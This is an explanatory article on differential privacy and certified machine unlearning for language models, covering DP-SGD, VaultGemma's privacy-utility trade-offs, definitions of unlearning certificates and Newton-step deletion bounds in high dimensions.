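# Provable privacy and deletion guarantees weaker than differential privacy, and what they mean for large models

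## What does differential privacy promise, and what does it cost a large model?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in its data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for analyzing sensitive datasets, and it has since become the standard by which researchers judge privacy in machine learning. For a language model, the computation is training, the records are pieces of text, and the result is the model. The guarantee is strong but hard to achieve for large models, so researchers have looked for weaker provable guarantees, such as that the influence of certain records has been removed from a model or that the model will not reproduce a certain text.

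### How a model comes to reveal its data

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In each of many thousands of training steps, a program measures the model's error (the loss) on a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Pretraining is the first, long run, over general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run of the same procedure on narrower data, such as a hospital's notes. It often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small adapter instead. The best-known kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices.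 In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained about 1 million parameters this way in a model of 1 billion.

Nothing in this procedure stops a model from storing individual examples, and attackers can exploit that. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and guesses whether it was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. In extraction, the attacker makes the model output text from its training data, for example by typing the opening of a document and letting the model continue word for word. Extraction is worse, but revealing membership alone can do harm if the dataset consists of one clinic's patients. DP is designed to hide membership because membership is easier to learn than contents. An attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the training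 data also can't recover its contents from the model beyond what they could have guessed anyway.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can stand for any property of the finished model, such as "completes this sentence with that phone number". Leaving δ aside, one record can make such an event at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and almost 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8. δ is a small probability added to this limit, and it has to be well below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the inequality while exposing somebody's data on most runs. The inequality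 holds whatever the attacker's abilities, even if they have unlimited computing power and know every other record in the dataset.

Several useful properties follow from the definition. Under the post-processing property, nothing anyone does to the model afterwards can weaken the guarantee, unless they go back to the data. People can prompt the model, compress it or fine-tune it on other data without changing ε for the original records. Under the composition property, if a developer runs several private computations on the same data, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. This makes it possible to account for a training run of many thousands of noisy steps, although plain addition overstates the total. Modern implementations calculate a tighter bound using Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions, as Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DP-SelFT*.

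Group privacy, the guarantee for k records instead of one, is weaker. It comes from applying the inequality k times in a row, which replaces ε with kε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). Protection therefore weakens quickly when the same information appears in several records. At ε = 2, a text that appears in seven records is protected only at ε = 14, which allows an event to become 1.2 million times as likely.

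### What ε means for membership inference

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a record goes into the training data, and an attacker then inspects the model and guesses. Write a for the probability of a correct guess when the record is in, and b for the probability of a correct guess when it is out. Applying the definition to the event "the attacker answers *in*" gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) + δ. Applying it to "the attacker answers *out*" gives b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ. Adding the two and solving for the average gives a ceiling on the attacker's accuracy:

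(a + b)/2 ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest possible accuracy (δ near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An attacker who guesses blindly is right 50% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the attacker learns almost nothing, while at ε = 8, a common choice in papers on language models, the theorem rules out almost no attacker. The theorem only gives an upper bound on the attacker's success, and real attacks usually stay well below it. Confidence in privacy at ε = 8 therefore comes from experiments with known attacks, which is the kind of evidence DP was meant to replace.

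### One step of private training

The standard way to train a network with DP is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It adds clipping and noise to the ordinary training step. After drawing a random batch, the program computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it, dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C) so that its length never exceeds a limit C. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the batch size B, and updates the parameters with the result. Clipping limits the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the sum, and the noise hides the remaining change.

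Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an average batch of about 518,000 examples, σ of about 0.61 and 100,000 steps. One example can therefore shift the averaged gradient by at most 1.9 millionths of C, while the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1.2 millionths of C. Because the example's effect can be larger than the noise, the rest of the protection comes from choosing batches at random. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data filled sequences of 1,024 tokens, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. It would then have been used about four times in the whole run, at steps that no observer knows.

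The same figures show why differential privacy makes a large model harder to train. The noise is tiny in each coordinate, but its total length across a billion coordinates is about 0.04. The sampling error from using a batch instead of the full dataset is at most about 0.0014. So even with half a million examples per batch, the privacy noise is more than 25 times the sampling error.

The noise added for differential privacy is a bigger problem in wider layers. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) compares the signal and noise in the update to a weight matrix by their spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. Clipping holds the signal at a fixed size, while the noise grows with the square root of the layer's width. If the developer rescales the whole update to keep training stable, the signal shrinks in proportion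 to one over the square root of the width. Wang and colleagues stress that noisy methods still reach useful results when noise dominates. However, training then needs more data and larger batches.

Clipping also takes extra memory or computation because it requires the length of each example's gradient, not just the sum of the gradients. *Opacus*, a common software library, stores every gradient separately, which takes a lot of memory. *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* describes an alternative, GhostClip, which saves memory by computing gradients more than once.

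### The cost of training from scratch

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models (an older type that fills in masked words) of up to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then fitted curves to predict the loss for other combinations of model size, data, computation and ε. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, the loss barely improves beyond 10^20 operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To train a 1-billion-parameter model optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations. These figures are extrapolated from small models, though the VaultGemma team later used a refined version of the method and predicted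 their model's final loss to within 1%.

VaultGemma is the best test of how well a model performs under such a privacy budget. Its guarantee, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B (Google's model of the same size, trained without differential privacy) and GPT-2 (which OpenAI released in 2019). Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card identifies the benchmarks.

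| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-c (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
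| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest in factual recall, as expected, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single text. Some of the gap is due to Gemma 3's newer architecture and training recipe. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, say that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

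In return, the model appears not to reproduce its training text. The team took about a million samples of that text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact matches and none within a 10% edit distance, whereas every non-private Gemma model produced both kinds of match at a detectable rate.

Sinha and McKenna interpret the guarantee to mean that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This is fair for extraction, because a model's chance of producing 50 particular tokens it hasn't seen is usually minute, and would remain so if training on them made it seven times larger. But it is too generous for membership inference, because ε = 2 still lets an attacker be right 88% of the time about whether a sequence was in the training data. The guarantee also treats each copy of a document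 as a separate record, and the team's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By group privacy, seven identical sequences have a combined ε of 14, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, although calculating ε directly for the group might give a somewhat lower figure. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a person whose details appear on many web pages. Sinha and McKenna themselves say that protection per user would be better wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom.

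As of early December 2026, apparently no one has publicly used DP to pretrain a model larger than VaultGemma. Google's engineers have fine-tuned models of several billion parameters with DP internally, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind VaultGemma, but the pretrained model it mentions is VaultGemma. Two studies from September and November 2026 that needed a privately pretrained language model also used VaultGemma.

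### The cost of fine-tuning

Most work on training large models privately therefore starts from an ordinary pretrained model and applies DP only to the fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. This is less demanding than using DP throughout training, but the model can still perform much worse than it would without DP.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) compares four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA in three ways: normally, with clipping alone, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, DP lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 74.6% to 58.0% for Gemma 3 1B, and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the accuracy of guessing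 among three answers. Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy and often improved it, so the loss came from the noise. Some of the loss probably reflects the experiment's design. Noor and colleagues kept the learning rate and the batch size of 64 fixed to make the comparison fair, and DP training generally needs much larger batches. Careful tuning would likely recover part of the loss, but it has not closed the gap so far. Sha and colleagues, who choose which layers to train so as to limit the harm from noise, raised the average accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model at ε = 5 from 65.0% to 67.3%, and they still describe the gap from ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

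Accuracy on classification tasks also doesn't capture all of the harm. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles it had never seen. They then had it write articles on the same topics and scored the share of claims that the originals supported. On articles about AI, fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the score from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the model reached 33.8% at ε = 16 and only 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. Differential privacy therefore removed most or all of the gain from fine-tuning, at budgets where the membership bound is already close to 100%. In a smaller experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 trained at ε of 13 or less failed to learn a fact even when it appeared 60 times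 in each of 15 passes over the data. This is desirable when the fact is a secret but harmful when it is a drug interaction, and DP-SGD cannot distinguish between them.

### Ways to ask for less

Much of this burden arises because DP's guarantee holds for every dataset, every record and every event, and therefore against every attacker. It also covers the model's weights, not only the text that users see. A developer who can give up one of these protections may need less noise, or none.

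The most direct way to reduce the burden of differential privacy is to protect only the records that somebody asks to delete. In certified unlearning, the developer trains normally and, after a deletion request, changes the model so that it is provably close to one trained without the record. Another approach is to compute a privacy bound for a specific record in a specific dataset. A text that resembles thousands of others may change the model far less than the worst case for which DP-SGD sets its noise.

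A guarantee can also be limited to a specific attack. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, but earlier researchers found even larger values effective against attackers who try to reconstruct a training example. PAC privacy instead relaxes the worst case over datasets. It treats the data as a random draw from some distribution and limits what an attacker can infer on average over such draws. A developer who keeps the weights private may settle for a guarantee about outputs alone, for instance that the model is very unlikely to emit a long passage from a protected book, regardless of what its parameters have stored.

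## What does a certificate of unlearning promise?

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to extend to models trained on the data, though the question is still open (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered one company to delete the models it had derived from former users' data. A developer can always retrain without the data, but for a modern model that may take weeks and cost millions of dollars. A certificate of unlearning is a proof that a procedure requiring less computation gives almost the same result as a process that never had the data. Researchers disagree about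 which process to use for this comparison.

### Comparison with retraining

Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the records to delete), R the retain set (the remaining records) and M the training procedure. A deletion procedure U takes the trained model M(D) and the forget set, and returns a new model U(M(D), F). U may also use R or other stored information, which the formulas below omit.

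*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart et al., 2019) requires the unlearned model, U(M(D), F), to have exactly the same distribution as the retrained model, M(R). The definition compares distributions because training usually involves chance, such as random starting weights, so even two retraining runs produce different models.

Exact deletion is easy for a very simple model. Suppose the model is the average of four salaries. If the salaries are 30, 40, 50 and 100 thousand, the average is 55 thousand. To delete the last salary, the developer multiplies the average by four, subtracts 100 thousand and divides by three. This gives 40 thousand, the same result as retraining on the other three salaries. Sekhari and colleagues use this kind of update to show that deletion sometimes needs no access to the retained data.

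A neural network has no such formula, so Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allowed a small difference and borrowed the way of measuring it from DP. For every dataset, every deleted record and every set S of possible models, they require

Pr[U(M(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. (The approximate version in *Making AI Forget You* bounds only one direction.) The ceiling on membership inference carries over from DP: at ε = 1, an attacker can guess correctly at most 73.1% of the time whether a model came from deletion or from retraining.

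Weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data, so a deletion procedure needs random noise to mask the remaining difference. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own feature. The weight on that feature is zero if the record was never in the data. If a deletion procedure shrinks the weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, yet anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows that the record was there.

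How much U can achieve also depends on what information it can use. Suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. Trained on {3, 9} or on {8, 9}, it stores 9. After the 9 is deleted, the right answer is 3 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the model and the deletion request are the same in both, so U cannot compute the right answer from them alone. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves lower bounds on the resulting error for several standard learning algorithms. A model that can handle arbitrary deletions without the retained data may therefore have to store more about its training data than an ordinarily trained model does.

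### The choice of reference process

Guo and colleagues' definition is hard to satisfy when training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always give the same model. The retrained model M(R) is then one particular model, w. Let S contain every model except w. The probability that M(R) falls in S is zero, so under the inequality U can produce a model other than w with a probability of at most δ. U therefore has to reproduce w exactly on almost every run, and adding noise at deletion time makes an exact match less likely. The developer has to put randomness into the original training instead, as Guo and colleagues do, which lowers accuracy even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

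Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by running the deletion procedure on both sides of the comparison:

Pr[U(M(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(M(R), ∅) ∈ S] + δ,

again in both directions, for every forget set up to a chosen size. The reference process trains without the forget set and then handles an empty deletion request. Since U can add noise in both cases, M may be deterministic. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), who adopt this definition in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, note that a model then pays nothing in accuracy until the first request arrives. The drawback is that the reference is no longer the model the developer would have deployed. It is that model after the noise.

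Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, are more permissive still. They require only that some procedure C exists, with access to the retained data alone, such that

Pr[U(M(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(R) ∈ S] + δ,

and the reverse. If C is ordinary training, this is Guo and colleagues' definition. If C is training followed by an empty deletion request, it is Sekhari and colleagues'. Nobody has to run C, because it exists only for the proof.

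Some references are too weak to be useful. For small models, researchers have often counted a deletion as successful if the resulting model minimises the loss on the retained data. But a large network can fit all its training data perfectly, and if it does, the original model already minimises the loss on every subset. The developer could then leave the model untouched and still meet the definition, as Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*.

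### Why a certificate doesn't guarantee a useful model

A deletion procedure could ignore its inputs and fill the model with random numbers. It would be certified under Sekhari and colleagues' definition with ε = δ = 0, because both sides of the comparison would come from the same random number generator. It would also pass under Koloskova and colleagues' definition, since C can be that same generator. The procedure removes all trace of the forget set, but it also removes everything the model learned from the rest of its training data.

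The comparison with retraining rules this out, provided that retraining works. Suppose retraining gives a model with over 90% accuracy in 99% of runs, while random weights reach that accuracy once in a million tries. Let S be the set of models with over 90% accuracy. The inequality requires 0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0.000001 + δ, so with a small δ, ε has to be at least 13.8. For a real network, ε would have to be far higher, because random weights would reach that accuracy far less often than once in a million tries.

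| Definition | Reference process | Leaves room for approximation if training is deterministic? | Does pure noise pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues (exact) | M(R) | No | No, unless training also gives noise |
| Guo and colleagues | M(R) | No | No, unless training also gives noise |
| Sekhari and colleagues | U(M(R), ∅) | Yes | Yes |
| Koloskova and colleagues | C(R), for some C | Yes | Yes |

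Papers that use the looser definitions therefore have to show separately that the model still works. Sekhari and colleagues use the *deletion capacity*, which is the largest number of records that a procedure can delete, even if an adversary picks them, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. Koloskova and colleagues measure accuracy directly. In one of their image-classification experiments, accuracy fell almost to zero during the certified noisy steps and recovered only through ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data.

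Even when unlearning is guaranteed to match retraining exactly, the resulting model can only be as good as the retained data allow. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this with estimating the probability that a fair coin lands heads. If 1,000 people each report one toss, half of them heads, the estimate is 50%. If 100 of the people who reported heads withdraw their data, exact deletion gives 400 out of 900, or 44%. The estimate is worse because the people who withdrew were not a random sample.

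### What the promise leaves out compared with DP

DP protects every record from the moment the developer releases the model. An unlearning certificate protects only the records in the forget set, and only in the model produced by the deletion. The earlier model may have memorised those records completely, and the deletion doesn't change any copies people kept. Comparing the two models can reveal more than either one alone. In the salary example, someone who saw both averages can calculate the deleted salary, 4 × 55 − 3 × 40 = 100. This is possible even though the deletion was exact (ε = 0), because the certificate covers only the new average on its own.

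A certificate of unlearning does not protect the records that remain. Guo and colleagues mention the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. Deleting an example removes one entry from a list, so it is exact and takes almost no computation, but the model still contains everyone else's data word for word. Koloskova and colleagues accordingly describe the forget set as private and the retained data as public.

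For the forget set itself, the protection is strong. The reference process depends only on R, so it stays the same whichever records the developer deleted. If the same retained data had originally come with a different forget set F′, both unlearned models would be close to the same reference. Applying the inequality twice gives

Pr[U(M(R ∪ F), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[U(M(R ∪ F′), F′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

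At ε = 1, any property of the model is at most about 7.4 times as likely under one candidate for the deleted text as under another, apart from the δ term, even to an attacker who has every retained record. This bound holds for all of the definitions above, if they cover forget sets of that size. Benarroch and colleagues require even less, because their certificate covers only one particular dataset and deletion request.

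### How DP implies unlearning

A model trained with DP needs no procedure for deleting a single record. If U returns the model unchanged, Guo and colleagues' inequality compares M(D) with M(R), where R is D without one record, and DP already guarantees that inequality. Google's VaultGemma, for example, has had an unlearning certificate of ε ≤ 2 for any one of its training sequences since its release.

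For a larger forget set of k records, the certificate is only as strong as group privacy. For a model trained at ε = 1, that gives:

| Records deleted | ε after deletion | Largest factor, e^ε | δ multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 86 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 | 12,818 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 1.6 × 10^43 |

With 100 deletions the certificate is vacuous, because the bound on every probability is greater than 1 unless the original δ was below about 10^−43. To finish at ε = 1 after 100 deletions, the developer would have to train at ε = 0.01 per record. For DP-SGD, Koloskova and colleagues calculate that the noise variance grows at least with the square of k. They tested this approach on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by training the last layers of a network with DP-SGD. Accuracy never passed 20%, even with a final ε of 50.

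Methods that look at which records to delete can do much better than DP, at least in theory. Sekhari and colleagues studied convex losses, for which any local minimum is also a global one, with n training records and d parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they show that DP allows the deletion of about n/√d records before performance on new data suffers, while their own procedure allows about n/d^(1/4). With 10,000 parameters, DP allows the deletion of one record in 100, and their procedure allows one in 10. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the DP approach, so a better analysis would not raise its limit. These theorems don't extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but they prove that certified unlearning is a weaker requirement than DP and can allow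 more deletions before performance suffers.

### The published model and the internal state

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) considers a company that keeps one set of weights secret and publishes a copy with noise added. When a deletion request arrives, the company trains the secret weights for a few more steps on the retained data and publishes a new noisy copy. The training removes most of the deleted record's influence, and the noise hides the rest. The guarantee covers only the published weights. If P is the publishing step, P applied to the updated weights must be (ε, δ)-close to P(M(R)).

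This certificate does not cover the secret weights, which may still carry traces of the deleted record. An intruder or a dishonest employee who copies them could find those traces. Neel and colleagues therefore define *perfect* unlearning, in which each update starts from the last published model, so the company need not keep any weights that fall short of the guarantee. "Perfect" refers to what the certificate covers, and the unlearning can still be approximate, with ε and δ greater than zero.

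The stronger version is harder to achieve. Neel and colleagues obtain it when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction and so has a single lowest point. For losses that are merely convex, their algorithms need the secret state. Their less demanding definition also has an advantage, because the algorithms add fresh noise each time they publish a model. A DP guarantee of (2ε, 2δ) therefore holds against someone who sees the models from before and after a deletion, which prevents the subtraction that exposed the salary.

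Even perfect unlearning covers only the state of the learning algorithm. A deployed language model may also draw on a search index, a cache or a memory of earlier conversations. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that any of these can keep the deleted text or reintroduce it. Neel and colleagues mention that the text may also have influenced a newer model that the old one helped to train. A developer who receives a deletion request has to trace all of these separately.

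### Deleting records and suppressing knowledge

People who ask a company to make a model forget something often care about what the model will output afterward. An unlearning certificate limits those outputs only as much as retraining without the deleted data would. Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence from *Harry Potter*, "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", which resembles sentences in many other books. A model that was never trained on *Harry Potter* might still predict much of it. Likewise, if a person's address appears in a deleted email and also on a retained web page, the retrained model can learn it from the web page, so even a perfectly unlearned model may output it.

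Concepts are harder still, because a concept may not correspond to any identifiable set of records. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it can find and retrains, but the model may still draw something that looks like Spiderman by combining what it learned from other images. They therefore separate *removal*, which takes listed data out of training, from *suppression*, which stops certain outputs, and argue that neither goal implies the other. Someone who exercises a right to erasure may have no interest in the outputs, and a filter that blocks a person's name doesn't change the weights.

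In 2026 researchers began to dispute what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should refer only to matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give other names to methods that make certain answers less likely, replace one fact with another or train the model to refuse. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also calls for separate terms. Bogen and colleagues had accepted that the word now covers both removal and suppression, and asked readers to keep the two apart. The narrower usage fits certificates better. A request to forget how to make a bomb specifies no F, so there is no R on which to train a reference model, and the right-hand side of the inequality is undefined. Someone would first have to make a policy decision about how much ordinary chemistry the model should lose.

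The vocabulary affects how researchers measure success. Many benchmarks score a model higher the less its answers resemble the forgotten text. Yoon and colleagues object that a model retrained without that text would often get some of these answers partly right, so a model that refuses every question scores higher than the retrained one while behaving quite differently. WMDP, a widely used test, measures how far accuracy falls on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no forget set, and Yoon and colleagues classify it as a test of suppression.

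In other respects a certificate achieves more than suppression can. Yoon and colleagues consider a model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. Blocking the original questions would leave the model's improved reasoning in place, whereas a model that matches retraining must lose any skill that came only from those records. Suppressed knowledge also tends to come back. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, recovered material that had seemingly been removed. A certificate that covers the weights rules out this kind of recovery, because the same changes would have nearly the same effect on the reference model. The deleted content can return only if the new data supply it or the model could have inferred it from the retained data.

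## How well does certified deletion work for simple models and for the last layer of a large one?

Certified deletion works best for linear models with a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and developers can calculate roughly where it moves when they remove a record. The loss of a large language model as a whole isn't strongly convex, but the loss of its last layer can be.

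### Removing a record with one Newton step

A linear model multiplies each feature of a record by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights w* at which the gradient of the total loss is zero. When a record leaves, the gradient of the remaining loss at w* is no longer zero, because the deleted record's share, Δ, is missing from the sum. Guo and colleagues correct for this with one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic and jumps to its lowest point:

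w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss at w*.

In ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, the loss is exactly quadratic. Suppose there are three records (x, y), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 8), with one weight w and a penalty of w². The best weight is B/H, where B is the sum of x·y and H is 1 plus the sum of x², which gives 30/15 = 2. To delete (3, 8), the developer computes that record's gradient at w = 2, which is 3 × (3 × 2 − 8) = −6 (leaving out a factor of 2 that cancels). Without that record, H is 15 − 9 = 6, so the new weight is 2 + (−6)/6 = 1. Retraining on the other two records also gives 6/6 = 1, so the deletion is exact and needs no noise.

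However, it needs the Hessian H, which can't be computed from the weight and the deleted record alone. This is a case of the problem that Radić and colleagues study. The developer has to store H or recompute it from the retained data.

For logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes/no questions, the curvature changes as the weights move, so one Newton step misses the new minimum slightly and leaves a small gradient u. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of u is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) for n records of length at most 1 and a penalty of strength λ. The direction of u can reveal the deleted record even when u is short, so they hide u by adding a random linear term, b·w, to the loss before training. After the Newton step, the weights are exactly what retraining would have given with the noise b − u instead of b. If the spread of b is much larger than the length of u, both noise values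 are about equally likely, and an observer can't tell which one produced the model. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, each coordinate of b needs a standard deviation of at least 4.4 times the length of u.

The leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, so the developer keeps a running total and retrains when it exceeds what the noise can hide. Guo and colleagues compute this total from the data. On handwritten digits, it was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, which allows correspondingly more deletions, but still far above the true error. Removing oddly shaped digits added more to the total than removing typical ones. Each removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training.

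### Gradient steps and deletion capacity

*Descent-to-Delete*, by Neel and colleagues, uses ordinary gradient steps instead of a Newton step. On a smooth, strongly convex loss, each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by at least a fixed factor. Suppose the weights start within one unit of the minimum and a deletion moves the minimum by at most one unit. The weights are then at most two units away, and enough steps to halve that distance bring them back within one unit before the next request. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), the running time is constant or grows logarithmically with the number of requests. It grows when the developer keeps only the published weights, because the steps must then also undo noise added earlier.

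Deletion capacity, the number of records that can be deleted before accuracy on new data falls too far, depends on how much noise is needed to hide the error that deletion leaves behind. In Sekhari and colleagues' analysis, deleting m of n records with one Newton step removes most of their influence before noise is added and leaves an error proportional to m²/n². Noise of that size in each of d weights has a total length of about √d · m²/n², which stays below a fixed limit as long as m is below roughly n/d^(1/4). With differential privacy, the noise has to cover the full effect of the m records, which is proportional to m/n. The total length is then about √d · m/n, so m must stay below roughly n/√d.

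### When there are as many parameters as records

These capacity results assume that each record's loss curves upwards by a fixed amount in every direction. *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows why this assumption fails when d is comparable to n. A record's loss curves along that record's own features, but in every other direction its only curvature comes from its share of the penalty, which shrinks like 1/n. Substituting that value into Sekhari and colleagues' formula makes the error bound proportional to m²n, so the bound gets worse as the dataset grows.

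A method can work even when the bound on its error is useless, so Zou and colleagues derived new bounds for n and d growing in proportion. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is at most about √(m³/n) after one Newton step and m³/n after two. They conclude that one step is unreliable even for a single deletion, while two are enough for any fixed number of deletions. But Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, prove in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that one step is enough.

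The two results differ because they use different noise. To hide an error of length r, Zou and colleagues' Laplace noise must have a length of about d·r/ε, while Gaussian noise needs only √d·r/ε. With d = 10,000 weights, the Laplace noise is 100 times longer. In their setting, noise changes a typical prediction by about its length divided by √d, or √d·r/ε for Laplace noise and r/ε for Gaussian noise. After one Newton step, r is about 1/√n. If d is close to n, the change from Laplace noise then does not shrink as the dataset grows, while the change from Gaussian noise falls like 1/√n. A second step reduces r to about 1/n, so the change from Laplace noise also shrinks as the dataset grows.

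| | Zou and colleagues | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Laplace | Gaussian |
| Guarantee, for all but a small fraction of datasets | No event is more than e^ε times as likely as under the reference process, or the reverse | Telling the two apart is at least as hard as telling a standard normal variable from one shifted by ε |
| Newton steps for a fixed number of deletions | Two | One |
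| Deletions covered as n grows | Fewer than about n^(1/3), with extra steps | Fewer than about n^(1/4), with one step |

Pandey and colleagues attribute the extra step to a "suboptimal" privacy notion. That fairly describes the noise, but ε doesn't mean the same thing in the two papers. At ε = 1, the Gaussian guarantee limits an attacker to 69% correct guesses, compared with 73% under Zou and colleagues' guarantee. However, the Gaussian guarantee allows rare outcomes that reveal the deletion almost completely. In (ε, δ) form, its δ at ε = 1 is about 0.13, whereas Zou and colleagues' guarantee has δ = 0. Someone who worries about rare but severe exposure could reasonably accept the extra step to get the latter guarantee.

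Zou and colleagues' negative conclusion is also less certain than their positive one, because they prove upper bounds on the error. One step could in principle do better than the bound, although their simulations suggest that it doesn't. Pandey and colleagues got consistent results in their own simulations, where n and d rose together from 500 to 5,000. The damage to predictions after one step stayed flat with Laplace noise and fell roughly like 1/√d with Gaussian noise.

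Either way, the capacity is much smaller than the earlier theory suggested. With a million records (n) and a million weights (d), the earlier figure of n/d^(1/4) would be about 32,000 deletions, while n^(1/4) is about 32. These figures ignore constants, and the papers measure accuracy differently, but those two factors can't explain such a large gap.

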